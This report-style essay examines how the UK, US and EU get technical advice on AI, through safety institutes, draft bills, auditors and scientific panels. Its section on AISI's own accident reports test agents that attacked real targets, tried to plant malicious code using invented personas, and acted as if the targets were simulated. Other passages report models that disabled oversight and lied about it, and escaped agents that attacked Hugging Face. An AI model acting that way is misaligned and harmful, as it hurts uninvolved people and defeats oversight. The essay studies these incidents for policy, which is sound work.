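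The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) effect on companies is easier to show than its effect on ministers. A documented case of the government dropping or rewriting a policy because of a particular AISI finding would show that it influences ministers, but the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so such a case could exist without the public knowing. The evidence that its staff have access to decision-makers is better. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, as its vice-chair and as a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). On 29 November the institute's two directors wrote to the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI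 Security Institute*). His office published the letter the next day, when he also called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The letter was written only a day before he made that call, so it is more likely to have accompanied a decision than to have caused it.

### The institute's own accident

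In July 2026 the institute was the source of an incident of the kind it was set up to prevent. It had asked AI agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. To see the most the models could do, it had left them connected to the internet and arranged for the companies' safeguards against hacking to be switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Some of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July.

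AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but conceded that several cases came close to causing it. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 runs with that model. The tenth was one of 35 runs with an OpenAI model.

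The institute stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and published its account a week later. In *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, a reporter at Obsolete called its 35-page technical report "admirably thorough". The institute listed its own mistakes. It had no monitoring designed to watch a test as it ran, and errors in some tasks made an honest solution look impossible. It had also judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It has since tightened its controls on internet access.

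Then it investigated the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic, which had an interest in how the public understood these events, published its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), on the same day in October.

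This matters for policy because a company can always explain bad behaviour in a test by saying that the model thought it was only a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault anyway. An official without technical staff would have had to trust the company's explanation or ask another company. Here the government had run the test and kept the records, and it could repeat the test. By comparison, the outside investigators examining OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face saw only the 18 days of activity that OpenAI let them see.

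But a government that tests dangerous systems can also do damage with them. The maintainer who rejected the code was one of the main safeguards in a government experiment, though they had never agreed to take part in it. The institute said it was working with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, on an outside review. It makes sense to require an outside review whenever a public laboratory has an accident, since a chemical company's investigation of itself would not be accepted as final.

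### The American and European offices

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within the standards agency NIST at about the same time as Britain. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The European Union set up its AI Office within the European Commission in 2024.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
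| Staff and money | About 100 staff; £360 million in total | About $10 million in 2026 | More than 140 staff planned at its launch |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | The Commission can demand information and access |
| Penalties | None | None of its own | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| Political protection | A part of a ministry, with no law of its own | A part of an agency, with no law of its own | Duties set out in the EU's AI Act |

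The British total covers several years, so it cannot be compared directly with the American figure. The Longterm Wiki puts AISI's annual budget at about £50 million (about $67 million), which would be more than six times CAISI's. Ten million dollars would pay about 50 people at AISI's top salary if none of it were spent on computers.

On paper the European office is by far the most powerful. The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to risks. But the planned 140 staff included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists, so it is unclear how many could examine a model. A legal right to inspect a model is of little use if the office's staff cannot understand what they find. Britain has mostly solved this staffing problem, but it lacks Europe's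 legal powers, so AISI can do little with its skill if a company refuses to cooperate.

CAISI has been the most exposed to politics. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025, soon after the change of president, and later joined Anthropic. AISI, by contrast, has survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister, although a future minister could close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law. Even a law would give it only limited protection, since Congress closed the OTA by ending its funding and never repealed the act that created it.

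In October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new White House task force on AI (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Neither official runs an AI laboratory. The task force can call on CAISI and the intelligence agencies for technical help, but advisers who are consulted on request are in a weaker position than those who attend every meeting.

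### Federal bills and outside auditors

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would greatly increase the government's need for technical staff. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although a June draft of one would have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

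| Bill | Who would test the models? | What could the government do? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that each advanced model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |

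The SAFE AI Act comes closest to employing AI researchers in government. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before it released them. That would cover cases like OpenAI's escaped agents, which California's incident rules missed. The act would also let CAISI require companies to keep a set level of human oversight over their research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. One of the act's sponsors, Don Beyer, enrolled in a master's course in machine learning in his seventies. Another, Sara Jacobs, argued that AI companies should not police themselves, because no other industry is allowed to (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

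Hashim and colleagues mainly criticize the bill's timetable. The Commerce Secretary would be able to halt a dangerous model almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, evaluators would start work in the second half of 2028. Some delay is unavoidable, because CAISI would have to recruit people with the expertise to work inside Anthropic or OpenAI, and Britain needed about three years to assemble 100 staff. In the meantime, the Secretary could halt a model but would have few people to advise on when to do so.

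The MONITOR Act would depend less on government recruitment, because outside organisations would do the testing. But officials would still have to read the results and decide whether to approve a model, and a regulator that cannot repeat a test is in much the same position as California's Attorney General. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would write into law what the Trump administration already does informally.

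On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each promised to set up a safety team and hire its own outside auditor by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The accord is not binding, as Semafor noted in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

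An auditor whom a company chooses and pays has a reason to go easy on it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who reported many readings just under the legal limit. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The White House could copy most of this by assigning the auditors itself and collecting the fees from all six companies, but it would still need technical staff to do the rechecking.

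### Staff who come from AI companies and go back

Employing researchers carries its own risk of regulatory capture. Most people who have trained a frontier model learned to do it at one of a few companies, so a government that wants their knowledge has to hire from the firms it oversees. Many of these hires will later want to return to those firms for several times the pay. An official who hopes to return might treat a future employer leniently without taking a bribe or even noticing the bias.

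Research on other agencies suggests that the danger is real but not inevitable. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents seemed to be of lower quality. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The prospect of a private job generally seemed to make these lawyers more aggressive, perhaps because a tough record showed employers their skill, but there were signs of leniency among those based in Washington.

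Which pattern AI evaluators follow may depend on what companies value in them. A company that wants its own models tested has reason to hire a tester known for breaking models, which should encourage hard testing. An official who writes rules or approves releases is more like a patent examiner, because a company gains directly from a favourable decision. AISI's staff have so far only been testers. The American bills would create officials who make decisions, or whose findings lead directly to them, and these officials would be more tempted to favour companies.

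No study has yet measured capture at AISI or CAISI, though people have moved between government and AI companies. Kelly went from running the American institute to Anthropic. Sunak, who told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", took paid advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025 and said the money would go to charity. Neither case shows that a decision in office favoured a later employer, but such moves might lead the public to suspect it, and a safety institute is not much use if nobody trusts its findings.

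Hogarth is a better example. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the taskforce. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and in May 2026 looked likely to reach $900 billion. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" but right. Requiring such sales addresses conflicts from investments but not from job offers. For those, governments can make officials wait before joining a company they have overseen, and keep them off cases that involve a past or likely future employer. But a researcher who would have to wait two years to return to the field may never join the government.

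Evaluators who work inside a company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would face a further pressure from working every day alongside the people they were judging. Partly for this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one nuclear power plant. AI evaluators could rotate much faster. Publishing their methods and results would also help, because outsiders could then check whether different evaluators applied the same standards. AISI keeps much of its research private, which makes that check harder, although some secrecy is unavoidable when the findings describe how to make a weapon.

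Companies can still influence a government that has no technical staff. Anthropic, for example, had been circulating its draft federal bill to lawmakers before *Politico* published it in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A lawmaker with no one to read such a draft critically has to rely on the company's summary or a rival company's complaints.

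## Scientific panels that advise governments

Few governments could hire a hundred people to work on testing AI models, as Britain did. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations (UN) body, wrote in its preliminary report that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It is cheaper for many governments to share a panel of scientists who read the research and explain what it shows. By the end of 2026 three such panels were at work. One produces the International AI Safety Report, one belongs to the UN, and one helps the European Union enforce its AI Act.

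People who design these panels usually start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) names it as a possible model for a "Commission on Frontier AI". Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but governments help to choose the scientists and the questions, comment on drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers. A government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it. The IPCC has prepared six reports in 37 years, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) links each of them closely to international climate policy.

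Approval also lets governments weaken the text. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants in a workshop on AI risk noted that the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates. Its reports had tended to understate how fast the climate would change. A similar panel on AI would face similar pressure, because AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks.

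### The International AI Safety Report

At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support a shared scientific review. The British government commissioned it and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

Governments nominate the members of an advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, but they do not control the text. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) lists nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They included AI researchers, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce.

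Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how more than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The government nominees, a group of senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations then commented on a full draft. The writers revised it with "full discretion" over the content, so a government could object to a sentence but not remove it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also commented, and had no veto either.

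The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan and Daron Acemoglu, who are more sceptical about what AI will do. Two others had taken part in the 2016 parliamentary debates, Nick Jennings as a witness in Britain and Marietje Schaake as a member of the European Parliament.

Neither edition gives a single estimate of how likely people are to lose control of AI. In 2025 Bengio's team wrote that some experts considered losing control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. The worst outcome the team mentioned was human extinction.

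The team then divided the question into parts that evidence can help to answer. To cause a loss of control, an AI system would need the ability to escape human control and a tendency to use it. The 2026 edition gives equal weight to where the system is deployed, because a system with access to cloud computers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. On ability, Bengio and colleagues reported that models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but that AI agents still lost track of long tasks. On tendency, they described an agent trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent had learned a slightly different goal from the one the researchers intended. Bengio and colleagues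 concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control.

This is more useful to a minister than the House of Lords committee's 2018 verdict, which relied heavily on how little progress there had been towards general AI by then. But a reader told that "some" experts find the danger implausible can't tell whether they are a tenth of the field or most of it. The IPCC gives such words fixed meanings, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. Nobody has the evidence to assign such probabilities to loss of control, but the report could have included survey figures alongside the competing views.

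The Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and it is hard to point to a law that depends on it. Its contributors have had more visible influence. Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the 2025 edition, was the first-named writer of the California report that Scott Wiener drew on for SB 53. Scott Singer, who also worked on the California report, helped write the 2026 edition. The phrase "evidence dilemma" appears in that edition, in the UN panel's report and in Singer's defence of SB 53. The overlap shows that the same ideas reached several governments, but it does not show that any clause of a law came from the Safety Report.

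### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel on 26 August 2025 by Resolution 79/325. The panel must publish a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may issue short briefs between reports. Like the IPCC's work, its work must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The resolution also limits the panel to non-military matters, which excludes cases like the false nuclear alarm that Konstantinos Karachalios described to the House of Lords.

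Governments disagreed about how much control to keep over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have a greater say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators never agreed on detailed rules of procedure and adopted a vague resolution instead. They also did not want the UN's digital office to run the panel's secretariat, but that office now coordinates it.

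More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 seats, according to António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, Guterres recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The vote was 117 to 2 (Desmarais, 2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China and Russia voted in favour. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, and UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* mentions an objection that the panel's mandate went too far.

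The United States is also missing from the countries listed in the 2026 Safety Report, although it had nominated Khan for the previous edition. China is on both lists. According to the UN panel, the United States has three-quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. Its government is therefore the one best placed to act on the panels' findings, but it has distanced itself from both panels. However, two Americans and two people from China sit on the UN panel in a personal capacity.

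About 24 of the 40 members (60 per cent) are clearly AI researchers, judging by their jobs and published work, compared with 12 per cent of the witnesses before the House of Lords. Perhaps ten more are borderline, such as specialists in how people use computers. The rest include the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, the social psychologist Sonia Livingstone and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh.

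The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the next week. It found that reliable methods of keeping control over highly autonomous AI were lacking, and that scientists could not guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions. The members presented the report as a "broad consensus" that none of them had to endorse in full. UN News (2026) reported that Guterres told governments "do not wait" at the launch, though no government has to respond to the findings.

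On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face, two months after OpenAI disclosed it. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are nearly the same three factors as in the Safety Report. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

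But the two bodies define loss of control differently. The UN panel defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The 2026 Safety Report reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. The Hugging Face attack plausibly fits the UN panel's definition but not the Safety Report's, since people did stop the agents. An official who read both could easily think the scientists had become much more alarmed, when part of the difference comes from the definitions.

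### The EU panel and its alerts

The EU's panel reviews research and can also ask officials to investigate a particular model. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, almost a year after the call for applications. They serve for two years and can be reappointed.

The Commission's 2018 expert group included industry representatives, but the new panel has stricter rules. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that no member may work for an AI provider or have a contract with one while in office, and that members' declarations of interest are public. These rules make sense for people who may trigger an investigation, but they exclude most of those who have recently trained a frontier model.

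The panel's main power is the "qualified alert", which it sends to the Commission's AI Office. Under the AI Act, the procedure works as follows:

1. The panel comes to suspect that a general-purpose model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it belongs in the Act's strictest category, models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.
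2. If the panel needs more facts, it can ask the Commission to demand them from the company. The Commission may refuse.
3. The panel sends a written alert that identifies a contact at the company and sets out the facts and its reasons.
4. The AI Office informs the European AI Board, on which the member states sit, and the Commission decides whether to investigate.
5. If it does, it can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the panel.
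6. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that does not comply.

An alert could also lead the Commission to put a model in the strictest category even if it is below the computing threshold. This partly answers Gavin Newsom's objection to computing thresholds.

No alert from the panel had become public by early December 2026. The panel was six months old by then, and the Commission's enforcement powers had begun only in August, so the lack of public alerts is little evidence of how well the system works. The system's weakness is that the Commission "may" act on an alert but does not have to. Still, officials would struggle to justify ignoring a reasoned warning from the panel if the model later caused harm.

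### How they differ from the climate panel

| | Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the members? | Governments nominate advisers, but not the writers | The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them | The Commission, after an open call | Governments nominate experts, and a bureau that governments elect makes the choice |
| Can governments edit the text? | They can only comment | No | The panel writes its own alerts | They approve the summary |
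| How fast is it? | About a year between editions, with updates | Yearly reports, with briefs when needed | Alerts at any time | Six to seven years between major reports |
| Must anyone respond? | No | No, but governments discuss the report at a yearly meeting | No, but the Commission can use legal powers | No, but governments have approved the summary |

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which ties them to its conclusions more closely than any other feature of the process. The AI panels dropped this step, so no government can delay or dilute their reports, but governments are also less bound to the findings. The EU compensates by connecting its panel to a regulator. The Safety Report and the UN panel have no such connection, so their influence depends on governments choosing to read their findings.

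### Speed

AI changes much faster than the climate. The UN panel cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would grow three- to eightfold between yearly reports. Even at the slower rate, it would grow more than a thousandfold between two IPCC reports six years apart. The evaluator METR has since estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026).

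The first full Safety Report was out of date before it appeared. Work on it ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced results for a model called o3. Bengio had to add a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself" had until recently thought out of reach. The second edition used evidence published before December 2025. It reported that researchers had seen early forms of the dangerous abilities in the laboratory, but that systems did not consistently show them in ordinary use. Less than six months after that edition came out, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

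The usual reply is that panels can publish more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* published an update on capabilities in October 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) and another on safeguards the next month (Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the UN panel's working groups report every six months and release extra reports on urgent topics. But publishing more often means less checking. The climate panel's long cycle allows several rounds of review, and Oweke points out that the UN panel's briefs receive less scrutiny than its yearly reports.

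Some conclusions also change slowly enough for a yearly report. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described much the same division among experts about loss of control as the 2025 and 2026 editions. Throughout that period, there was also no reliable way to guarantee control. Panels suit questions like these, but a minister who needs to know what last week's model can do should ask people who have tested it.

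### Selection

Critics can object that the choice of scientists determines a panel's conclusions. No one would expect the same report from a panel led by Yann LeCun as from one led by Roman Yampolskiy. Bengio, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

The reports do not support the crude version of this objection. Both full editions produced under Bengio's chairmanship stated that existing systems could not cause a loss of control and that some experts found the whole idea implausible. An alarmed chair with a free hand would probably not have included those statements. The writers in both years also included Sayash Kapoor, who, together with Narayanan, has often argued that people overstate what AI can do.

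Selection also matters because the panels share members. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members had already worked on the Safety Report: Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Charlotte Stix, who helped write the 2026 edition, is on the EU panel, according to the University of Cambridge. Governments should therefore not count agreement among the three panels as three independent opinions. Readers also cannot tell from the UN panel's "broad consensus" who dissented or from what. It would help if members who disagreed with a passage could publish their reasons under their own names, as judges do.

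Company ties are another concern. Oweke notes that four of the UN panel's members work mainly for large American technology firms, although governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of such firms. The members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from anyone. This promise is weaker protection than the EU's ban, but the UN panel only reviews evidence, so a member's employer has less to gain from the panel's decisions.

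### Social scientists and the public

The Safety Report has many technical contributors and concentrates on the most capable AI. Its senior advisers also include economists and social scientists, and bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, commented on the draft. The UN panel is broader in membership and subject. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) had recommended that a UN panel cover benefits as well as risks, so that as many countries as possible would take part. The panel's preliminary report covers jobs, education, elections and children's safety along with control of AI. This is closer to the mix of concerns Cian O'Donovan and colleagues found when they surveyed researchers.

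A broad panel can supply facts that a group of machine-learning specialists would miss. The UN panel gives the example of Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into Tigrinya has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A nurse who speaks Tigrinya would immediately notice this error, which most people who build translation systems would miss. Like the Cumbrian sheep farmers, the nurse has specialist knowledge without a formal qualification in it.

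But a panel with a broad scope has less room for each subject. The UN panel had three months to cover seven broad fields, while the Safety Report's 2026 edition has a section on loss of control. Many researchers therefore want the Safety Report to continue alongside the UN panel, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

None of the three bodies reserves seats for ordinary citizens. Defenders of the panels can reply that scientists are there to assess evidence, and that elected politicians then decide what to do about it. This is a good answer when the question is how much risk to accept, but it is less convincing when a panel decides which harms to examine, because that choice also depends on what people value. For the 2026 edition, Bengio's team narrowed the Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI. They left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to other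 bodies after what they called "extensive consultation", but no parliament voted on the change.
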